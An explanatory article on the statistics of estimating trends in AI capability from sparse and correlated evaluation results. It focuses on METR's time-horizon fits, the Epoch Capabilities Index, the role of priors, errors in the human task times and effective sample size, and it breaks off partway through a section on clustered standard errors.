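# Estimating trends in AI capability and risk from sparse, correlated evaluation results

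## What evaluation results are and how a prior enters a trend estimate

An AI evaluation is a test in which an AI model attempts set tasks and people or, more often, programs score the results. Researchers use evaluations to compare models and, by testing successive releases over several years, to estimate how fast AI systems improve. Forecasters extend these trends to guess when a model might do a month of a programmer's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that many developers of frontier AI (the most capable systems of their day) have committed to choosing safety measures according to what tests show about specific capabilities.

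A trend estimate may rest on a couple of hundred tasks and a dozen or so models, and many of the results partly repeat one another. Bayesian statistics suits this situation because it combines the data with an explicit starting assumption, the prior, and so gives an estimate with a stated uncertainty even when results are few. But when the data are weak enough, the estimate mostly reflects the prior, and readers can't tell this from the published number alone.

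### From single attempts to a table of scores

The smallest piece of data is one attempt at one task. METR, a nonprofit research group, gives a model a computing environment, some tools and a task, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia or repairing the input files of a molecular simulation. Each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail. For tasks that yield a continuous score, Kwa and colleagues set the pass threshold at human performance. METR now runs its tasks on Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models.

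A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, and its result is usually one number per model, the share of tasks solved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published a table of scores on three mathematics benchmarks. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.92 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 0.01 on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a competition for strong secondary-school pupils. GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 0.87 on OTIS Mock AIME and 0.25 on FrontierMath, a harder benchmark. No model in the table has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so any estimate of how far GPT-5 is ahead of the models of 2023 has to rely on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4's score on that test is weak evidence of its ability because, as Epoch AI explains, a wide range of abilities produces much the same score near 0 or near 1.

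### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR condenses its passes and fails into a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For each model it then fits an S-shaped curve that relates success to length:

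P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than the model's working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a two-hour task. Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, and found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months over that period. These estimates are for software and research tasks, and a later note for METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual use of a computer.

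The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI infers from many benchmarks. It grew out of a method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) for comparing models that never took the same test. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. METR bases the difficulty of a task on human working times, whereas Epoch AI has no such external measure and infers C, D and α together from the scores, so the units are arbitrary. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and five points corresponded roughly to one doubling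 of METR's time horizon when the index began. Because every fit uses all the scores, a model's ECI can shift when other models get new results.

### Four kinds of sparse data

Data are sparse when they are too few to fix the quantity of interest, and evaluation data can be too few in four places.

Extra attempts at each task are the easiest data to add. METR makes six attempts per task, according to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a model's true chance of passing a task is one half, its pass rate over six independent attempts will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Averaging over many tasks removes much of that noise. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time and failed about a third every time, and METR would probably have learned little from a seventh attempt at any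 task in those two groups.

Hard tasks cost far more to produce, because someone must devise them and a skilled person must spend a day or longer on each. In the suite METR introduced in January (METR, 2026), 31 of 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. With so few hard tasks, the S-curve is poorly constrained, because fitting it requires failures as well as successes and the best models fail few of the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, and concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months may be real or may be a statistical artefact. METR's original suite had the same problem. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum critique, counts just 14 tasks in it between one and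 four hours, the range through which the frontier moved in 2025. METR's next round of measurements appeared in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Each data point in a trend is a model release, and evaluators cannot produce more releases. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and some very old ones could not use the new tools without substantial changes. The trend is defined by models that were the best available when they came out, and only 11 of the 14 were. METR also skips some releases because it lacks capacity. Its tracker listed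 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a time horizon.

Finally, most models have not been scored on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues worked with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about 19% of the 6,802 possible scores, even after the researchers dropped every model with three or fewer. The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It leaves out everything released before 2023 because the data for those years are too sparse, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

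### Correlation in time and in space

Correlated results carry less information than the same number of independent results. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

Results are correlated in time because a company usually builds each model with data, methods and staff from the previous one. If one release lies above the long-run trend, the next probably will too. Three such releases in a row can look like an acceleration across the whole field when they all reflect one successful approach. The extreme case is a single model tested under several settings. Epoch AI's older table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with three different budgets for reasoning before it answers, at ECI values of 138.3, 139.1 and 139.2. These are not three independent measurements of progress in early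 2025. Epoch AI now merges a model's settings and keeps its best score on each benchmark, which removes the duplicates but not the correlation between successive releases.

Correlation in space usually means correlation between tasks or benchmarks with similar content. Two tasks are close if they call on similar skills, as do two debugging exercises built from the same template, or two coding benchmarks. METR groups similar tasks into families, and Kwa and colleagues weight each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, so that a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. Results are also correlated beyond these families. Different models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Among benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on the coding test SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and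 that several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A second coding benchmark would therefore partly repeat what SWE-bench Verified had already shown about Claude.

Space can also be geographic. If an institute gives the same safety test in thirty languages, or compares results country by country, the scores in Spanish and Portuguese will probably be closer together than the scores in Spanish and Korean. The thirty scores would then carry less information than thirty unrelated ones. The same statistics apply whether distance is measured on a map or by differences in exam content.

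Correlation does not always make a trend less certain. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones will raise every model's time horizon, moving the whole trend line up while barely changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any particular model's horizon. This reasoning depends on the models sharing the error. It is weaker when old models' scores come from short tasks and new models' scores from long ones, because an error in the long tasks then moves only one end of the line.

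### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a model passes a task in 3 of 4 attempts, and let p be its true chance of passing. The raw pass rate gives an estimate of 0.75 for p. A Bayesian estimate also uses a prior, which is the probability distribution assigned to p before using the data. People who know nothing about the task commonly choose a uniform prior, under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

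The likelihood is the probability of the observed results for each possible value of p. For three passes and one failure, it is proportional to p³(1 − p). This is about 0.105 at p = 0.75, 0.063 at p = 0.5 and 0.006 at p = 0.2, so the results fit 0.75 best but hardly rule out 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the attempts are independent once p is known, so the likelihood will be wrong if they are correlated and the analyst ignores it.

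The posterior is the distribution of p after the prior has been combined with the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, then rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior. Here it is 20p³(1 − p), the Beta(4,2) distribution. Its mean is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, compared with 0.75 in the raw data. The middle 90% of its probability lies between 0.34 and 0.92, a range called a 90% credible interval. Epoch AI also reports the ECI as a posterior mean with a 90% credible interval.

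The drop from 0.75 to 0.67 is the prior at work. A uniform prior is the same as Beta(1,1), and it acts on the mean as if the model had already made two attempts, with one pass and one failure. In general a Beta(a,b) prior followed by s passes and f failures gives a Beta(a + s, b + f) posterior, and the posterior mean is a weighted average:

posterior mean = (a + b)/(a + b + n) × prior mean + n/(a + b + n) × raw pass rate

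where n is the number of attempts. With a = b = 1 and n = 4, the prior has a third of the weight. A sceptic who started from Beta(2,8), which has a mean of 0.20 and counts as ten earlier attempts, would arrive at 0.36 from the same four results. After 300 passes in 400 attempts the two analysts would report 0.75 and 0.74, and their disagreement at the start would hardly matter.

A prior can influence a trend estimate in more places. An analyst may put a prior on the slope itself, and if the data are sparse, the estimated slope stays close to that prior, an effect known as shrinkage. The prior may instead apply to the abilities. Epoch AI's *Methodology* specifies wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty and uses no release dates, so the ECI model does not assume that newer systems are better. A penalty on large parameter values can also act as a prior. Ho and colleagues fitted their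 earlier version by least squares with such a penalty, which is mathematically equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. METR's fits also contain a penalty, and in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in it that had affected its published measurements. Drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons also assumes that the doubling time is constant over the period.

Anyone who makes or reads such an estimate therefore needs to know how much of the reported trend was measured and how much was assumed. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with largely the same models in both estimates. METR thinks it likely that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR also had to estimate the length of the 26 long tasks that have no measured human times. If those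 estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, a point that a METR note credits to Tom Cunningham. More attempts at the same tasks would not correct such an error, and METR's published intervals do not include it because they come from resampling tasks and attempts.

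## Turning pass and fail results into a measure of ability

METR turns its pass and fail results into a trend in two stages. It fits a success curve to each model's results to get the model's time horizon, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. Other analysts would make different choices at both stages, and in 2026 several people refitted METR's data to find out how much those choices matter. They disagree considerably about how long the horizons are, especially at 80% success, but much less about how fast the horizons grow.

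### A curve for each model, then a line

The curve is again P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), with task length t, 50% horizon h and steepness β. A program finds the h and β that make the model's actual passes and fails most probable. It fits each model separately, so GPT-5's results don't affect the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, and it doesn't use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the exponential growth in METR's plot is therefore an empirical finding rather than something built into the method.

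The fitted curve also gives the task length for any other success rate. Inverting σ turns a probability p back into log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Dividing by β and solving for t gives:

t = h · ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the fraction equals 1, so t is h. At p = 0.8 the fraction is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Together these imply a slope β of roughly 0.6, because (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1 and a tenth of 12 hours is 72 minutes. If β were 0.9, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of more than two and a half hours. The 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the slope, which is harder to estimate than the midpoint.

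The second stage is an ordinary regression of log h on release date. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per unit of time, and its inverse is the doubling time. For example, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings in 35 months, so the doubling time is 4.7 months. METR instead fits its line to all the models that were the best available when they were released.

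The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that a model's 80% horizon could fall when the model gets better at tasks it passes a fifth of the time, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. A few failures on very short, trivial tasks can also flatten the curve. If the curve predicts success with 99.9% probability and the model fails, the log-likelihood drops by 6.9, compared with 2.3 if the predicted probability was 90%.

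Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, demonstrated the effect in March 2026. He changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell this much only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon is closest to the upper end of the task suite.

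### Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

METR's curve has one input for each task, its length in human time. Two one-hour tasks get the same predicted success rate even if one is routine for an AI model and the other needs a skill it lacks. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, drops this assumption by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post of February 2026, Jonas Moss applied its standard two-parameter version to METR's results:

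P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

This has the same form as the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with θ for the AI model's ability, b for the task's difficulty and a for the slope. The slope belongs to the task, whereas in METR's fit it belongs to the AI model. Moss let b rise in proportion to the logarithm of human time and added a random deviation for each task. Abilities followed a trend in release date, so one Bayesian fit did the work of METR's two stages. With a straight-line trend, the doubling time came out at 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1, which is close to METR's own estimate. (Moss also tried curved trends, which fitted about as well.)

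When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean two things. Moss defines the typical horizon as the length at which the model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the model passes 80% of attempts on tasks drawn at random from all those of that length.

A small example shows why the two definitions differ. Suppose a model has log-odds of 1.39, or an 80% chance, of passing the average one-hour task. Half of the one-hour tasks are easier than that by 2 log-odds units, and half are harder by 2. The model passes 97% of attempts at the easy tasks and 35% at the hard ones, for an average of 66%. The pass rate is only 17 points higher on the easy tasks because it can't exceed 100%, but it is 45 points lower on the hard ones. The tasks would have to be shorter for the average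 to reach 80%. If the model instead has a 50% chance on the average task, it passes 88% of attempts at the easy tasks and 12% at the hard ones. These still average to 50%, so both definitions give the same 50% horizon.

Moss found that difficulty varied widely, which created a large gap between the typical and marginal horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published figure of about 15 minutes. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, that METR computes something like the typical one, and that METR's 80% figures are therefore too high by roughly a factor of ten.

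Thomas Kwa of METR, who led the original time-horizon paper, replied under Moss's post that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. When METR fits its curve, the data near one hour include every attempt at every task of about that length, including the hard ones. METR never works out what an average one-hour task would be, so it cannot report a typical horizon. Kwa added that errors in the human times and real differences in difficulty both flatten METR's curve. Removing the errors should steepen the curve and give the marginal horizon, and also removing the differences in difficulty should steepen it further and give the typical horizon. On this reasoning, METR's 80% horizon should be the shortest of the three and the typical horizon the longest. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, and Moss's were 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes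 for the marginal. The typical horizon was longer than METR's, as expected, but the marginal horizon was shorter.

Barry had built his own Bayesian version of the time-horizon model. He agreed that the marginal definition was right and used it. His 80% horizons for recent models were still about twice as high as METR's, though mostly within the uncertainty bounds. He thought his results differed from Moss's because METR had only estimated the length of some tasks, often badly. Moss's model has a single parameter for how much difficulty varies among tasks that take humans the same time, so it treats a bad estimate as a real difference in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. Barry defined his horizons only for tasks with measured human times.

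Moss conceded that METR's method does not compute the typical horizon but doubted that it computes the marginal one, which requires explicitly averaging over the random differences between tasks. Moss also accepted that the estimated times would explain the short marginal horizons. Moss added that with one human time per task, any model of the errors would depend largely on the prior.

Later work by Nguyen and Fithian is evidence against the factor of ten. They too gave tasks of equal length different difficulties, and they averaged over those differences explicitly, as Moss's marginal definition requires. For the strongest models, the resulting success curve is nearly the same as the one from a plain logistic fit in which all models share one slope. If ignoring differences in difficulty inflated 80% horizons tenfold, the two curves would be far apart at 80% success. The 80% horizon is still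 much less certain than the 50% one, and Barry's and Moss's results differ on whether METR's figures are too low or too high.

### Other curves through the same results

The logistic function is used for convenience. No known theory of how AI models fail implies it, and other S-shaped curves fit the data about as well. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which analyzed a collection of mathematical programming problems, compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time increases. The two curves ranked the AI models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

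The choice of curve can greatly change the 80% horizon. If the probability of success on a task of length t is e^(−λt), the 50% horizon is 0.69/λ and the 80% horizon is 0.22/λ, which is always about a third as long. Under the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.6, it is a tenth as long.

In the March 2026 comparison for METR, Barry fitted about ten alternatives to each model's results. Among those that kept the logistic shape, one gave all AI models the same slope, and another capped the success rate at 99.5% so that an occasional failure on a trivial task would no longer distort the rest of the curve. A Cauchy curve, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly, has a similar effect. A Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis, treats failure at a task as a death. Other fits assumed no formula and followed local averages of the success rate.

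For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other models varied less. Compared with METR's curve, the alternatives mostly gave recent models shorter 50% horizons (by up to 35%) and often longer 80% horizons (by up to 100%). We would expect this pattern if failures on easy tasks make METR's curves too shallow.

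Barry also tested how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. For every AI model, he removed each family of similar tasks in turn, refitted the curve to the rest and predicted the model's success on the missing family. Removing single tasks would have made the test too easy, because similar tasks would often have stayed in the data. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best, both by squared error and by likelihood. When Barry gradually moved the separate slopes closer to their average, the predictions kept improving, so each model's own slope apparently contains more noise than information. With a shared slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours.

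The choice of tasks can matter more than the curve. When Barry left out METR's public tasks, about 15% of the total, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. The fall came almost entirely from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Barry concluded that a few tasks can move a horizon substantially, and he regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

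None of this affects the trend much, because the estimates for a model like Opus 4.6 change by only a fraction of a doubling and the trend covers many doublings. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that many different curves reproduce the exponential growth in horizons.

### Whether equal steps in horizon are equal steps in ability

METR's curve also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log t in the formula with a flexible function f(log t), which can never fall but may be steep in some places and flat in others. All the AI models share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI models in general. METR had previously fitted a separate flexible curve to each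 model, but these curves predicted no better than the logistic.

The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 3 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains have the same height on METR's plot.

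Nguyen and Fithian used the function in two models. The simpler one only bends the logistic curve. The fuller one is an item response model where a task's difficulty is f(log t) plus two deviations, one for its family and one for the task itself. It also allows the results of repeated attempts at a task to be correlated. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all fails, but in METR's data 83% are. The fuller model therefore gives repeated attempts less weight.

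To compare the two new models with a shared-slope logistic curve, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both new models were more accurate than the curve under all twelve combinations of four accuracy measures and three ways of weighting tasks. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new horizons for these AI models lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

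The item response model also estimates each AI model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than the horizons Nguyen and Fithian calculated themselves. Each ability estimate uses results from the whole suite, so a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes barely affects it. METR's plot therefore seems to be a good measure of ability on these tasks, but its labels in minutes are misleading between 2 and 30 minutes.

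The straight-line relationship may not continue beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's tasks covered. If difficulty levelled off between, say, two days and two weeks of human time, horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability, and a logistic curve would not show that this had happened. This became a practical concern in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. Their update includes an appendix on time horizon diagnostics.

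### Errors in the human times

Every fit so far has treated task lengths as known, but many of those lengths are based on only a few people's times. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate, which can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes an easy and a hard version of the same task, both written by the contributor. METR's dataset put the easy one at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

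In his work for METR, Barry measured how far single human attempts and estimates fall from a task's true length. For single attempts, he looked at how much times varied among people who completed the same task. For estimates, he compared METR's estimate of a task's length with the time a person later took to do it. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, so with four successful people per task, 80% of the averages would fall within a factor of about 1.7.

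Random errors in the task lengths flatten the curve by adding successes at the long end and failures at the short end. Among the tasks with the longest labels, overestimates are more common than underestimates, because an overestimate is one way for a task to get a long label. Suppose a task takes 4 hours but is labeled as 12. A model that passes it gets credit for a 12-hour task, which raises the 50% horizon of a model near the top of the suite. Another 4-hour task may be labeled as 30 minutes. A model that fails it appears unreliable on half-hour tasks, which lowers its 80% horizon.

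Barry first tried a crude correction, capping every task length at 8 hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. He took this as a sign that the long horizons didn't come from a few wildly overestimated tasks. But the cap doesn't correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a two-hour task labeled as six hours.

His other method was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It makes the errors worse on purpose, measures how the answer responds, and extrapolates back to no error at all. Barry went through four steps:

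1. He set the size of the existing errors. The logarithm of a task's length has a standard deviation of 0.78/√n if n people completed it, and 1.05 if METR estimated it. He assumed no error for the set of very short tasks, which METR had timed in a different way.
2. He added random errors with λ times the existing variance, made 200 such datasets for each value of λ, and fitted the success curve to every one.
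3. He fitted the relationship between the added error and the horizon with the formula (new horizon)/(original horizon) = e^(cλ), where c measures how sensitive the horizon is.
4. He set λ to −1. The total error variance is 1 + λ times the original, so λ = −1 corresponds to data without error, and the corrected horizon is the original one times e^(−c).

For Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's usual curve, c is about 0.45. Doubling the error variance raises the 50% horizon by 57% on average, and removing the error lowers it by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The corrected values for four of the curves are as follows.

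| Success curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |

Before the correction, these curves give 50% horizons of about 8 to 12 hours. After it, the estimates agree to within about an hour. The shared-slope curve hardly changes, which is another point in its favour. On private tasks alone, the corrected values are lower still, between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes.

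The correction is very uncertain because SIMEX has to extrapolate into a region without data. When Barry added about as much error as he believes the data already contain, the result ranged from no change to an increase of 150% in the 50% horizon. Overall, he judges that errors in task length inflate the newest models' 50% horizons, which should be reduced by around 30%, though he can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. The 50% horizon barely changed for models before Claude Opus 4.5. The 80% horizons tended to rise.

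The corrected values for Opus 4.6 all fall within METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours, near its lower end. For this model, 7 or 8 hours is a better single estimate than 12. The trend would change much less. Using 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6 and keeping GPT-4 at 4 minutes would lengthen the doubling time between them from 4.7 to 5.1 months.

### Which errors change the doubling time

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (29 November 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through both stages of METR's analysis, from task lengths to horizons to doubling times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.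 ErnestScribbler has published the analysis code, practically all of it written by AI, so others can check it.

The doubling time is stable because many errors in task length shift every model's horizon by the same factor, just as an unusually easy set of tasks would. METR believes its times are probably too long for an expert, because the people it pays know less about the context of a task than someone who does such work every day. This error makes a 12-hour horizon hard to translate into a real working day, but it doesn't affect the growth rate if it lengthens short and long tasks by the same factor.

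By contrast, leaving out people's failed attempts lowers the horizons. METR averages only the successful times, so a task that most people fail may get its length from the one or two who finished quickly. The HCAST contributor's notes describe a hypothetical task that takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours and would get about the same measured length as one that takes 1 to 10. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. For Opus 4.6, this would undo much of the reduction that Barry obtained with SIMEX.

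An error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the doubling time. For example, METR may give its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test and has asked METR for data on. The times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones, and so would recent models' horizons. If the people who did the 12-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the 4-minute tasks, the growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be 8.5 doublings instead of 7.5, and the doubling time would be 4.1 months instead of 4.7.

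## Allowing for correlation between tasks, models and dates

Random errors average out as results accumulate, but more slowly when the errors are correlated, as they are between tasks in the same family and between successive releases from one company. An analyst who treats such results as independent will usually report an interval that is too narrow.

### How many independent results there are

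Suppose a group contains m results, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

σ²/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If m results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is (σ²/m)(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The first factor, σ²/m, is the variance the mean would have if the results were independent. Survey statisticians call the second factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect. Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

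METR's 228 tasks fall into about 80 families, an average of 2.85 tasks per family. With ρ = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 1.85 × 0.5 = 1.93, so the 228 tasks count as about 118 independent tasks. That figure is too high because the families range from 1 to 20 tasks. When sizes differ, m should be the family size averaged over tasks, not over families, which gives large families more weight. If that average were six, the 228 tasks would count as about 65.

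The same formula applies to repeated attempts. Barry's note for METR gives eight as the typical number of attempts per task. If their correlation were 0.7 (also an illustrative value), the design effect would be 5.9 and the eight attempts would count as about 1.4 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would count as only 1/0.7, which is also about 1.4. At that correlation, new families of tasks are a much better use of money than more attempts.

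Few evaluators publish ρ, but readers can work it out from published standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, calculated once as if all questions were independent and once allowing for groups of related questions. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in several languages. The last two columns follow from Miller's figures if all groups in a benchmark are the same size.

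| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error, grouped ÷ independent | Implied ρ | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,890 |

RACE-H has far fewer questions than DROP but carries more information. If ρ in METR's suite were in this range, the 228 tasks would carry as much information as 114 to 195 independent tasks.

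In a trend estimate, ρ should be the correlation between errors around the trend, which can be much lower than the correlation between raw scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single component captures 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. If the five were equally correlated, ρ would be about 0.88 and they would carry as much information as 1.1 independent benchmarks. But the component rises with release date, from Llama 2 in July 2023 to o1-preview. Much of the correlation exists because newer models score higher on everything, which is the progress the analyst is trying to measure.

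### Correlation between releases

For releases in order of date, a common assumption is that each one's distance from the long-run line equals φ times the previous one's distance, plus a new random error. Statisticians call these first-order autoregressive errors. For estimating a mean, n such releases count as approximately

n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

With 11 releases and φ = 0.5, this gives 3.7. The approximation is meant for long series, and the exact figure for 11 is 4.2. With φ = 0.9 the formula fails, giving 0.6 of a release when the exact figure is 1.4.

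A slope needs its own calculation because it compares late releases with early ones. An error that lasts for the whole period moves both ends of the line by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged, but one that lasts for only three or four releases can tilt the line. The table shows the results for 11 evenly spaced releases, with illustrative values of φ.

| φ | The 11 releases count as (for a mean) | True standard error of the slope ÷ standard error with independent errors of the same size | True standard error of the slope ÷ typical figure from ordinary regression |
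|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The third column shows that strong correlation does little damage to the slope estimate but much more to its reported uncertainty. Ordinary regression estimates the size of the errors from the scatter around the fitted line. When errors drift slowly, the line follows part of the drift, so the points lie close to it and the trend looks precise. METR fits its trend by ordinary least squares, so a good visual fit is weak evidence that the slope is accurate.

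As with errors in the human times, an error shared equally by all releases does not change the slope, but one that grows with ability biases it. None of the methods below corrects this bias, because resampling the tasks or widening the interval does not move the interval's centre.

Shared errors also cancel out when an analyst compares two models on the same test. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

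√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. With equal standard errors and r = 0.73, the average correlation between the models in METR's original study, the result is about half of what one would get by treating the tests as unrelated. The separate intervals around two horizons can therefore overlap even when the growth between them is fairly certain. By contrast, trends in the 50% and 80% horizons do not confirm each other independently, since METR reads both from the same two-parameter curve.

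### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

Clustered standard errors are the simplest remedy. They estimate the correlation from the data, so the analyst does not have to choose ρ. Miller's formula is

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

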